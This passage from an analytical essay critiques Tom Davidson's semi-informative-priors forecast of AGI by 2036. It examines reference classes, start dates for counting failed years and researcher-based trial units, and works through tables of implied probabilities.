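| Chemical elements | 1789, Lavoisier's definition | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Genetic engineering | 1927, components of DNA unknown | 2020, rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing | 93 |
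| Solar power | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 |

The median wait on this list is 75 years and the mean is 78. If AGI were typical of the list, the median would correspond to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson gives 1/100 to 1/50 as the naive reading, and keeps 1/50 as an optimistic estimate for people who think AGI resembles the quicker items. A first-trial probability of 1/50 implies an even chance of success within 50 years.

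The items fit their class loosely. Steam power, solar power and computing all start with a working machine and end with its widespread use, whereas AGI counts as achieved once it exists. Davidson's definition narrows this difference by also requiring AGI to cost no more than a human, since first machines are seldom that cheap. Few of the items were explicit goals at their start date. Nobody was trying to complete the standard model in 1895 or build an atomic bomb in 1930. Davidson suspects that goals announced in advance succeed less often than open-ended exploration of a new area. The choice of endpoints matters little, however. Removing steam, solar, computing and electrification, the four items that measure how far a technology spread, only lowers the median from 75 years to 69.

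### What a list of successes leaves out

A more serious problem is selection bias, which Davidson acknowledges. He picked these examples knowing that they had succeeded, and the projects that failed are missing.

The table covers a large number of hypothetical projects that all start with the same first-trial probability and one virtual success. It excludes every project that has not succeeded within 150 years, which is slightly longer than steam power took, and shows how many remain and how long they took.

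| First-trial probability | Projects that succeed within 150 years | Median time among those successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 75% | 30 years |
| 1/100 | 60% | 43 years |
| 1/300 | 33% | 60 years |
| 1/1000 | 13% | 70 years |
| 1/10,000 | 1.5% | 74 years |

The median time to success among projects that succeed never exceeds 75 years, half the length of the window, however hard the projects are. This is because a project that had almost no chance but succeeded anyway is about equally likely to have done so early or late. A list of successes with a median of 75 years is therefore what one would expect if nearly all such projects fail. Eleven hand-picked cases are too few to establish that, or to distinguish a first-year probability of 1/300 from 1/10,000, though if anything they count slightly against 1/50. Choosing among these values requires the share of projects that succeed (the middle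 column), which can't be calculated from a list of successes.

Davidson allows for the bias by dividing his estimate by three. He has two reasons for not dividing by more. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field makes a sustained effort in it, and people tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long run of trials suggests that a project is promising. Second, most experts think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the items on the list than the failures.

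Davidson has other reasons for caution. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may also take the form of thousands of specialised systems, as the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed, which could require many separate breakthroughs and take more than a century. Together, these reasons lead him to a conservative estimate of 1/300. He checks it against the 25% chance it implies for the first 100 years, which feels roughly right to him. No data supports the change from 1/100 to 1/300, which amounts to assuming that a quarter of such fields, instead of half, reach their goal within a century.

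His lower bound requires much weaker assumptions. He argues that, given what research has achieved in other fields, it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance within 100 years of sustained effort, or less than 1% within 30. Each condition implies a first-trial probability of about 1/3000, though he would probably go no lower than 1/1000. The 3% figure is too high only if more than about thirty comparable fields fail for each one that succeeds. It seems safe to assume a lower failure ratio for fields that have lasted a century, but less safe for everything that ambitious people have ever tried to do.

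### A limit on expected breakthroughs

If AGI deserves a moderate probability because a serious field is trying to build it, so does any other technology that a serious field is trying to build. Davidson worries that applying the method to all of them would predict an absurd number of breakthroughs. To test this, he supposes that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. He puts the expected number that arrive within ten years below 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1/100 on the chance of success in the first year. If the expected number is below 0.25, the bound drops to 1/300.

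The working formula gives similar totals if each of the ten technologies has AGI's record of 64 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, each has a 5.8% chance of success over the next ten years, so the expected number of successes is 0.58. With 1/300, it is 0.27. But it is 0.81 with 1/50, and only 1.3 even with Laplace's 1/2. The test therefore depends on whether one expects about half a transformative technology per decade or somewhat more, which seems hard to be sure of. The result depends just as much on the number of technologies. With five instead of ten, every total halves, and 1/50 passes the test comfortably at 0.41.

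Davidson gives very little weight to the precise numbers. He concludes that first-year probabilities above 1/100 might lead to implausible predictions elsewhere, and says he found no good argument that lower ones would.

A related objection is that the method would give too high a probability to wild events, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs for such events would differ. No serious field is working on them, so the first-trial probability should be lower. People have sought the elixir of life for a very long time, so there are more failures to count. It would also be reasonable to give more weight to the possibility that such events are impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair reply, but it means the forecaster has to account for the difference between AGI and the philosopher's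 stone when choosing the inputs, since nothing in the formula distinguishes them.

### The rarity of transformations

Many people doubt that AGI will arrive soon because its effects seem too large to be realistic. Davidson thinks a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is to develop, and he quantifies this objection. If developments that transform work and society arrive with some yearly probability, AGI's yearly probability must be lower, because AGI is only one of the developments that could have such an effect.

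Davidson assumes that two such transformations have occurred, presumably the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Karnofsky used as his yardstick for transformative AI. He also assumes that the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Modern years bring far more progress than ancient ones, so their chance is much higher than the historical average. This gives an upper bound of 1/130, almost forty times the yearly chance of about 1/5000 implied by two events in roughly 10,000 years without the weighting.

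The bound rests on at most two data points. As Davidson says, there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. If so, the historical rate is zero out of zero relevant cases, and one would need something like Laplace's rule to get any number.

The bound of 1/130 on the first-trial probability is higher than a sceptic might expect. It gives a 7.7% chance of AGI by 2036, almost twice Davidson's central figure for yearly trials. Someone who gives AGI less than 1% by that date therefore needs a reason beyond the size of its effects, unless they reject the weighting by progress. A first-trial probability of 1/5000 would give only 0.3%.

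### Mathematical conjectures

The best data come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures take to resolve, without picking them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. If that chance stayed constant, half of all conjectures would be resolved within about 117 years.

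These data avoid the main fault of the list of eleven, because a conjecture enters the record when someone states it, whether or not anyone ever proves it. Some selection bias remains, since conjectures proved within a month seldom become notable, which would make the measured rate too low for conjectures in general.

Davidson nevertheless considers this the least informative of his four classes, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. A conjecture is one exact statement, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof settles it, which is why the data on conjectures are so good. AGI is less well defined, since it covers nearly every cognitive task and also has to be affordable.

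He generally thinks that when no reference class is both relevant and well documented, one should weigh several weak arguments together. This works best when the arguments can go wrong independently. Here, though, he chose all four classes and judged their relevance himself, and for three of them he also supplied the decisive figure.

### What the range does to the forecast

The table lists the four classes and the chance of AGI by 2036 that each value implies, assuming yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

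| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
| Technologies that fields were attempting in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat |
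| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Every first-trial probability in the table gives a forecast well below the 20% from Laplace's rule. Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives forecasts of 1.5% to 8.9%. The forecast varies less than the first-trial probability because failures lower a high starting probability proportionally more than a low one. Doubling the first-trial probability from 1/2000 to 1/1000 roughly doubles the forecast, from 0.77% to 1.5%, but doubling it from 1/100 to 1/50 only raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%.

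(Epoch AI's guide says that Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 4%. That is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a forecast of about 15%.)

Davidson leans towards the higher end of his range and would pick 1/300 if he had to choose, "perhaps higher". That is the conservative estimate from the first class, which he reached by adjusting the durations of successes until the chance for the first century seemed right. The 4.2% for 2036 is therefore largely a restatement of the judgment that a field like AI research has about a one in four chance of succeeding within 100 years. He acknowledges that he sometimes uses his view of a reasonable forecast to constrain the inputs.

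One of his reasons for keeping the first-trial probability at or below 1/100 is questionable. He notes that with a much higher value, the failures up to 2020 would be strong evidence that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, for example, those failures would raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to 67%. This is a good reason to distrust a high value today, but the model already counts those failures separately, so also using them to choose the starting value is the double counting that Sempere warned about.

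### The optimists at Dartmouth

Davidson accepts Sempere's point that the founders' optimism is some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but he finds it hard to justify a value above 1/50. How much that optimism should change a forecast made in 2020 depends on the method used to account for it.

Suppose you give the optimists a 10% chance of having been right, and take their view to mean a 1/10 chance of success in the first year. If you use 1/300 for the other 90%, the average chance for the first year is 1.3%, or about 1/77. With that average, the working formula gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, more than double the 4.2% it gives with 1/300 alone.

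Under the optimists' view, 64 years of failure had only a 12% chance, compared with 82% under the other view. If you keep the two views separate and reweigh them by how well they predicted the failures, the optimists' share falls from 10% to under 2%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.4%. The founders' hopes would have been very useful to a forecaster in 1956, but by 2020 the failures had refuted most of them. Averaging the two views into one first-trial probability exaggerates the importance of those hopes, because the average doesn't show that most of the first-year chance came from the view that has since failed.

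### Other reference classes

Reviewers of the report suggested several alternative classes. One was six ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon. Only flying to the moon has been achieved. If people had been trying to achieve each for 2,000 years, one success in six would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000 and a 0.16% chance of AGI by 2036, less than a twentieth of Davidson's 4.2%.

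This comparison is unfair to AGI if a trial is a year of sustained effort by a research field, as Davidson defines it. For most of those 2,000 years, nobody was doing research that could have led to a moon landing. Davidson's own list also includes the moon landing, but counts only the 69 years from 1900. It is therefore a quick success in one class and an extremely slow one in the other, only because the two classes start counting at different times.

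Reviewers also proposed two other reference classes, hard business problems and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. Business problems would probably raise the estimate, since companies tend to choose problems they expect to solve within years, but this may also mean they have little in common with AGI. The time from idea to realisation is closer to what the model needs, but only if the data include ideas that nobody has realised. Otherwise the data have the same bias as the list of eleven. Epoch AI concludes that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the final result, and the gap between 0.16% and 4.2% supports this.

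### How serious is a serious field?

Even once the classes are chosen, their boundaries are vague. Davidson admits that "ambitious", "high impact" and "serious" are imprecise, and the estimates depend heavily on them. In the late 17th century, Isaac Newton and other leading natural philosophers tried to turn base metals into gold and believed it was possible. A forecaster of the time could have counted gold-making among the feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and given it a 25% chance of success within a century. We know alchemy was a false start partly because it failed. If a field counts as serious only when it is on the right track, the class has a good success rate by definition, and a forecaster in 1956 could not have known whether AI research belonged in it.

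The vagueness also makes the method insensitive to small changes in what is being forecast. Davidson doubts that his judgments would respond to a slightly different definition of AGI. Programs that could do nine-tenths of cognitive tasks, or all of them at twice the cost of a human, would be easier to build than AGI and should arrive sooner, yet the same four classes would probably lead him to the same 1/300. Larger changes do make a difference. For a grandmaster-level chess program, which would not transform society, he would drop the class of transformative technologies. For superintelligent AI, he would give less weight to the class of feasible technologies that a field is trying to build.

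### The data that would help

Most of these disputes concern one unknown, the share of ambitious goals that research fields reach within a given time. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson says that ideally he would have gathered data on this share. He instead used the list of successes as an intuition pump, and says in the main report that he would be excited to see others do the empirical work.

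Such a study would have to start from lists of goals that people wrote before they knew the outcomes. Goals that scientists and engineers named around 1920, for example, now have a century of results. The study would include every listed goal, record how long serious work on each continued, and count how many succeeded within 20, 50 and 100 years. A success rate of 9% within a century would support the bottom of Davidson's range, and a rate of 50% would support the top. The dates of the successes would also help estimate the number of virtual successes. If researchers reached the easy goals early and few of the others later, the yearly success rate would drop quickly, and a small number of virtual successes would fit best.

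A sample of only 40 goals could narrow Davidson's tenfold range for the first-trial probability to a fourfold one. If 10 of 40 comparable and independent goals had succeeded within 100 years, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 14% to 40%. This corresponds to first-trial probabilities of about 1/600 to 1/150, and to a 2.3% to 7.0% chance of AGI by 2036.

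## When should the counting of failed years begin?

Most of the forecasts so far have counted 64 failures, one for each year from 1956 to 2020. That number depends on the start date, which Davidson defines as a time before which the failure to develop AGI provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Only failures after that date lower the estimate.

The lack of AGI in 1850 is no evidence about how hard AGI is to program, because nobody then had a computer or was trying to build AGI. By 1970 researchers with computers were trying, so another year of failure was at least a weak sign that the task is hard. People who disagree about when to start counting failed years usually disagree about what a real attempt requires, which could be a research field, a machine, enough computing power, or just the ambition.

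### Five candidate dates

The usual choice is 1956, because the Dartmouth workshop that year founded a field with the explicit aim of building AGI. This date also best fits Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, which he based mainly on the record of serious research fields. He mentions the possible objection that AI in 1956 was a young branch of computer science that might have been a fad, and not yet a serious field on a par with physics or chemistry.

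The count could start in 1945, when the first digital computer was built, because having a computer may matter more than having an established field of AI research. In 1950, six years before the Dartmouth workshop, Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think.

The case for starting the count in 2000 is that a computer as powerful as the human brain first became affordable at about that time. By Davidson's definition, this means $1 billion would buy machines capable of 10^15 operations per second, his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate for matching the brain. If AGI needs roughly that much computing power, earlier attempts could not have succeeded, and their failure is no evidence of how hard AGI is to build on adequate machines.

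The count could start much earlier if AI research is seen as the latest stage of an older project. One possible start is about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of reckoning in 1651. Another is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate parts of their work for as long as societies have existed, and AGI would automate all of it.

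### When the date matters

Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date, treating each calendar year as a trial and assuming no AGI by the end of 2020 and one virtual success.

| Start date | From 1/50 | From 1/100 | From 1/300 | From 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
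| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The choice among the three modern dates makes a real difference only if the first-trial probability is high. The forecast is 16/(N − 1 + n + 16), and moving the start from 2000 back to 1956 adds 44 failures to n. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, this raises the denominator from 85 to 129, which cuts the forecast by a third. The forecast hardly changes with a probability of 1/1000, because the denominator only rises from 1,035 to 1,079.

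There is also a limit to how much a late start can raise the forecast. A forecaster who ignored every failure up to 2020 would get 25% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, 14% with 1/100 and 5.1% with 1/300. At Davidson's central value of 1/300, starting in 1956 gives 4.2%, so a later start can add less than one percentage point.

Early start dates seem to affect the forecasts much more. With a start in 5000 BC, every forecast is about 0.2%, because some 7,000 failures outweigh any first-trial probability in the table. If that calculation were sound, counting failures from far enough back would be a strong argument against AGI arriving soon.

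### How much should an ancient year count?

The calculation treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 2010s. As Epoch AI points out, it implies that people in ancient times were as likely to build AGI in any given year as people are today. Davidson corrects this by giving each year a weight, scaled so that the years from 1956 to 2020 count as one trial each on average. He tries three ways of setting the weights:

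- world population, on the assumption that twice as many people make twice as much technological progress;
- the percentage growth of the world economy;
- the percentage growth of French GDP per person, as a measure of technological progress in a leading country. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

He considers growth in a leading country the most relevant of these measures and population the least, but the more relevant measures have worse data. The results are similar whichever measure is used.

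| | Population | Economic growth | Technological progress | No trials before 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | 168 | 220 | 139 | 0 |
| AGI by 2036, from 1/2 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 20% |
| From 1/100 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| From 1/300 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| From 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Nearly 7,000 years count as only 139 to 220 trials, so the average year before 1956 has a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the weight of a modern one. The forecasts rise from 0.2% to between about 1% and 7%, or between 1% and 5% with half a virtual success. An ancient start is therefore a reason to avoid the top of Davidson's range, but it gives little reason to change a forecast already near the bottom.

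The weights also show that the earlier table's forecasts for 1650 are too low. Those forecasts count each of the 306 years from 1650 to 1956 as a full trial, which is more trials than the weighted count gives for the whole period since 5000 BC. With weighting, the forecast for a 1650 start must fall between those for 5000 BC and 1956. At 1/300, that is between 2.7% and 4.2%, whereas the table gives 2.3%.

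The ancient years probably should not lower the forecast even this much. Since the formula depends only on the sum of N and n, a forecaster who starts at 1/300 in 5000 BC and then sees 139 failures reaches 1956 with a yearly chance of 1/439. But the 1/300 is a judgment about AI research as of 1956. To hold that view in 1956 and still count from 5000 BC, a forecaster must have started at about 1/161. Their forecast for 2036 is then 4.2%, the same as if they had never counted the ancient years. An early start lowers the forecast only for someone who thinks the history of labour-saving inventions shows that 1/300 was too high for 1956, and it would be simpler to state that view directly.

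### The forecast at the end of 2026

Davidson's figures stop at 2020. The table below, which is not his, applies the working formula to the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by then. That leaves ten years to 2036. The table also adds a start date of 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and brought deep learning into the mainstream of AI research.

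| Start date | Failures by the end of 2026 | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 26 | 12% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 14% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

With a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 10/379, where 70 is the number of failed years and 10 the number remaining. In 2020 it was 16/379. The denominator is the same because each year without AGI moves from the remaining years to the failed ones. The forecast for a fixed date therefore falls linearly, here by 1/379 a year, and reaches zero at the end of 2036. It has fallen by three-eighths since 2020, whatever the start date and first-trial probability.

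Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having less time left, rather than from the six additional years of failure. If the failures had stayed at 64 and only the years remaining had dropped to ten, the forecast would be 10/373, or 2.7%. The six extra failures lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the shorter period lowers the forecast from 8.9% to 5.8%, and the extra failures lower it to 5.6%.

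A forecast over a period of constant length makes this clearer. At 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years was 4.22% at the end of 2020 and is 4.16% at the end of 2026. A forecaster who expected a wait of about three centuries has learned almost nothing from six more years. (The same holds, more loosely, for Davidson's combined forecast, which falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if one rules out AGI by 2025.)

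### Is there an independent reason for a late start?

Late start dates raise the forecast, so it is fair to ask whether people choose them for that reason. Davidson is open about where he uses them. In his central forecast, he counts calendar years from 1956 and includes a late start only through one of the compute models, which gets 15% of the weight. In his high-end forecast, he gives late starts 80% of the weight and combines them with a first-trial probability of 1/100. This is a sensible way to find an upper bound, but it gives no reason to think the late date is right.

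The case for a late start date needs evidence other than the record of failure, because a later date always makes that record more probable. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, a forecaster who counts from 1956 would have given the 64 failures up to 2020 a 43% chance. One who thinks success was impossible before 2000 would have given the same record a 71% chance, and one who thinks it was impossible before 2021 would have given it 100%. If start dates were chosen by how well they fit the record, the best one would always be today, which also gives the highest forecast probability of AGI.

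The argument from brain-scale computing does offer such support, but the date it gives is not very firm. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell tenfold about every six years on average. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Carlsmith's median estimate, the start moves from 2000 to about 2006. The $1 billion budget is also generous, given that training GPT-3, the largest AI system of 2020, cost about $4.6 million. With a budget of $10 million, the start would move to about 2012.

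The argument for starting in 2000 or 2012 also uses evidence that Davidson's isolated forecaster is not supposed to have. The 2000 start depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, which Davidson excludes. The 2012 start breaks his rules more clearly, because the forecaster could not know that deep learning had worked.

Anyone who does use this evidence should apply it to the future as well as the past. If AI research had no chance of producing AGI for its first 44 years because it lacked something essential, it may still lack something else. Suppose that in 2020 you counted failed years from 2000, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, but thought there was a one in four chance that some necessary ingredient would remain missing through 2036. That would lower your forecast from about 12% to 8.9%, the same as the 1956 start gives.

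Davidson suggests a more modest delay for people who think AGI could not have arrived in the first few years because research has to proceed in stages. If they think the field had no chance in its first ten years, they can count from 1966. This raises the 2020 forecast from 4.2% to 4.3% with 1/300 and from 8.9% to 9.5% with 1/100. He admits that the chance would really have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. He also argues that, because people knew so little about how hard AGI would be, it would be unreasonable to assume the chance was still very low 30 years after Dartmouth. The start should therefore be no later than about 1986, and starting then gives 4.6% and 11%. This seems the better-supported kind of late start, and it changes the forecasts little.

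A late start is also a poor way to express the belief that deep learning changed the prospects for AGI. Counting from 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the yearly chance had fallen to 1/356 by the end of 2012. Restarting the count at that point only returns it to its value in 1956, and anyone who considers deep learning a real turning point presumably means more than that. Moving the start date to 2012 raises the forecast for AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 3.1%. Also raising the first-trial probability to 1/100 brings it to 8.1%, but they would then have to defend tripling that probability, since it accounts for most of the increase.

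The isolated forecaster would still have noticed one change around 2012, because the annual letters include the amount of computation used for AI. According to Davidson, spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. A model that relies on a start date accounts poorly for such a surge, because it gives no weight to the years before that date and equal weight to every year after it, however much the effort grows.

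## What changes when researchers are counted instead of years?

The calendar-year model treats AGI as equally likely to have arrived in 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, and in 2019, when more than 20,000 researchers published in the field. Davidson addresses this by counting research instead of years, which raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Other ways of counting the same research give estimates from 3% to over 70%.

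### One researcher-year, one trial

The simplest version counts each researcher-year, one person's work for one year, as a trial. If the field grows exponentially, most trials are recent. At 11% growth a year, the total research ever done doubles about every six and a half years. Half of all AI research up to the end of 2020 would date from 2014 or later, and the 16 years to 2036 would contain more than four times as much research as the 64 years before them.

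Combined with Laplace's 50% chance for the first trial, this unit gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, the highest figure in Davidson's sensitivity analysis. (The 71% corresponds to growth of about 8% a year. At 11% it would be 81%.)

Much of that comes from Laplace's starting probability. Suppose you instead choose the first-trial probability so that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years of Dartmouth, the same chance that a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives with calendar years. If research grows at 11% throughout, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.2%, compared with 4.2% from counting years. But only about 4 of the 25 percentage points fall in the first 80 years, and the other 21 fall in the last 20, between 2036 and 2056.

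Davidson rejects counting researchers partly because it concentrates the probability of AGI in a short period. With exponential growth and one virtual success, half of the probability falls within a window of about 21 years around the date when cumulative research reaches the median requirement. Someone whose median is 50 years would have to think AGI two and a half times as likely to arrive in year 50 as in year 30 or year 70. Davidson sees no reason for someone who is deeply unsure how hard AGI is to hold that view.

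He also objects to the result of counting researcher-years over a long record of failure. Each failed year lowers the estimated chance per researcher-year, but the following year has 11% more researchers, and in the long run the two effects cancel. The chance for the next year settles at 9.9% and stays there, even after a thousand years of failure.

A second option is to count percentage increases in the number of researchers working in a given year. This allows for diminishing returns when many people work at once, but not for diminishing returns over time. Davidson finds the results plausible but the justification weak. He prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far, which allows for both kinds of diminishing returns.

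With that unit, a trial requires more work as the field grows. If a field has ten researchers in 1956 and grows steadily by 11% a year, one trial takes about one researcher-year in 1956 and about 760 in 2020, but the field completes it in about five weeks in both years. Steady growth therefore produces the same number of trials every year, so 1957 again counts as much as 2019. However, the forecaster can now distinguish a fast-growing field from a slow-growing one.

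### Where the 1% comes from

Davidson derives this unit from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, the easy ideas have already been found, so each further step takes more work.

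Let R be the total researcher-years so far. Moving A to the left-hand side and integrating over time gives

A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δR

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k is a positive constant. Each 1% increase in R therefore multiplies A by the same amount, 1.01^m. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. Now assume that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that every 1% rise in R does too.

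The derivation works only if φ is below 1. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. Each researcher-year would then add the same percentage to A, and it would be correct to count each one as one trial. The evidence is against this, because the number of researchers grew exponentially for much of the 20th century while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A Chicago Booth summary of the research gives an almost 24-fold increase for corn and soybeans.

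The exact value of φ does not matter as long as it is below 1, because it changes only how many 1% increases in A correspond to a 1% increase in R. Diminishing returns from adding researchers in the same year do not matter either, provided they are equally strong in AI and in the fields used for comparison.

As Epoch AI notes, the model does not start from zero research. If it did, the first research would be an infinite percentage increase, which would seem to make AGI certain in the first hour. With ten researchers in 1956 and 11% growth, the smooth exponential curve implies that people had already done about 96 researcher-years of relevant work. That number is an artefact of the curve, but replacing it with 10 would only lower the central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 7.2%.

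### What counts as an ordinary year

Counting researchers instead of years requires a new first-trial probability. Davidson converts his existing figure of 1/300 rather than looking for data on how many researcher-years other ambitious goals required. That figure was a judgment about a serious research field, and such fields usually grow, so some ordinary rate of growth was implicit in it. If AI research had grown at that rate, counting researchers should give the same answer as counting years, but faster growth means more trials.

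For the ordinary rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. The figure comes from the earlier working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). For AI research he uses 11%. Trials are percentage increases, so the two rates have to be compared in logarithms:

ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 = 0.1044 / 0.0421 = 2.48

Each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. Putting these into the working formula gives

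40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%

The forecast rises by less than a factor of two and a half, because faster growth adds failures before 2020 as well as opportunities after it. The forecast would be 9.8% if only the years after 2020 counted for more.

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by 2.48 gives 16/(121 + 64 + 16), which is the calendar-year formula with a first-trial probability of 1/122. So when growth is steady, counting researchers is equivalent to counting years with a higher first-trial probability. If growth is the same before and after 2020 and the count starts in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the field grows, which is the answer from Laplace's rule.

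The table gives Davidson's forecasts for 2036 at different rates of growth. The last column uses a higher ordinary rate, 8.6%. (The appendix of his report prints those results under the heading 4.3%, but they fit 8.6%.)

| Growth of AI research | Ordinary years per year | From 1/100 | From 1/300 | From 1/1000 | From 1/300, ordinary rate 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
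| 7% | 1.6 | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 16% | 11% | 5.3% | 7.6% |

The 2% at the bottom of Davidson's range comes from a low first-trial probability and 7% growth, and the 15% at the top comes from a high first-trial probability and 16% growth. Moving the start date to 2000 raises the top of the range to 25%.

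### Why equal percentages?

The derivation depends most on the assumption that each 1% rise in A has an equal chance of producing AGI. Davidson gives two reasons for it. His uncertainty about how much progress AGI requires spans several orders of magnitude, so going from 100,000 researcher-years to 200,000 should be about as likely to produce AGI as going from 100 million to 200 million. He also has the impression that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress.

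Nobody knows what A is for AI, and a percentage change means something only on a scale with a natural zero. Chess ratings have no natural zero, because the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, but it would change what a 1% improvement means. A similar doubt applies to the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, the writer accepts that finding on the scale the economists chose, then asks why that scale should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's density takes far more researchers today than it did in 1971, but each researcher adds far more transistors.

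The forecast changes a great deal if equal absolute steps in A count as trials. With φ at zero, A is proportional to total research, so each researcher-year is again a trial. Suppose a field that grows at 4.3% has a 25% chance of success within 100 years, and AI research starts at the same size but grows at 11%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 73%, compared with 8% if equal percentage steps count as trials. The earlier figure of 3.2% was also based on researcher-years, but there the 25% described a field already growing at 11%. Researcher-years are therefore of little use to someone with only a rough idea of the chance of success in the first century, because the same 25% can lead to either 3% or 73% depending on the growth rate assumed for that century.

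The failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence about which unit to use. The forecaster who ends up at 73% would have given that failure a 38% chance, and the one who ends up at 8% would have given it 65%, which favours the percentage unit by less than two to one. Davidson's first argument for that unit is stronger. Someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million has no good reason to put most of the probability at the far end. This is enough to prefer the percentage unit, but the 8% then follows from not knowing the size of the task, and someone with a real estimate of that size should use that estimate instead.

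### Is 4.3% the right comparison?

The 4.3% is the growth rate for American research as a whole, and AI research would have grown that fast if it had kept a constant share of the total. But the largest fields dominate that average. As Davidson acknowledges, it could come from a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%.

Growth in the number of researchers also varies a lot between fields. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers is roughly 6% to 7% a year. Chicago Booth reports that the number of researchers across 15,000 American companies grew 2% to 5% a year. Davidson's alternative growth rate of 8.6% is at the high end of the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, and lowers his central estimate to 5.1%. A growth rate of 6.5%, close to that for chips, would give an estimate of 6.1%.

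Davidson says the comparison would ideally use the fields behind the 1/300. Most of these, such as flight, antibiotics and genetic engineering, began with few people and ended with very many. Nobody has measured their growth for this purpose, but a new field that becomes a large one must grow faster than research in general for a long time. Part of AI's seemingly unusual growth is probably typical of young fields that last, so about 5% or 6% is easier to defend than 8%.

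### How fast has AI research grown?

None of Davidson's sources directly reports how many AI researchers there were each year, so he has to infer their growth from other counts:

- the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, according to the 2019 AI Index, his preferred source;
- all AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years, according to the OECD;
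- attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018;
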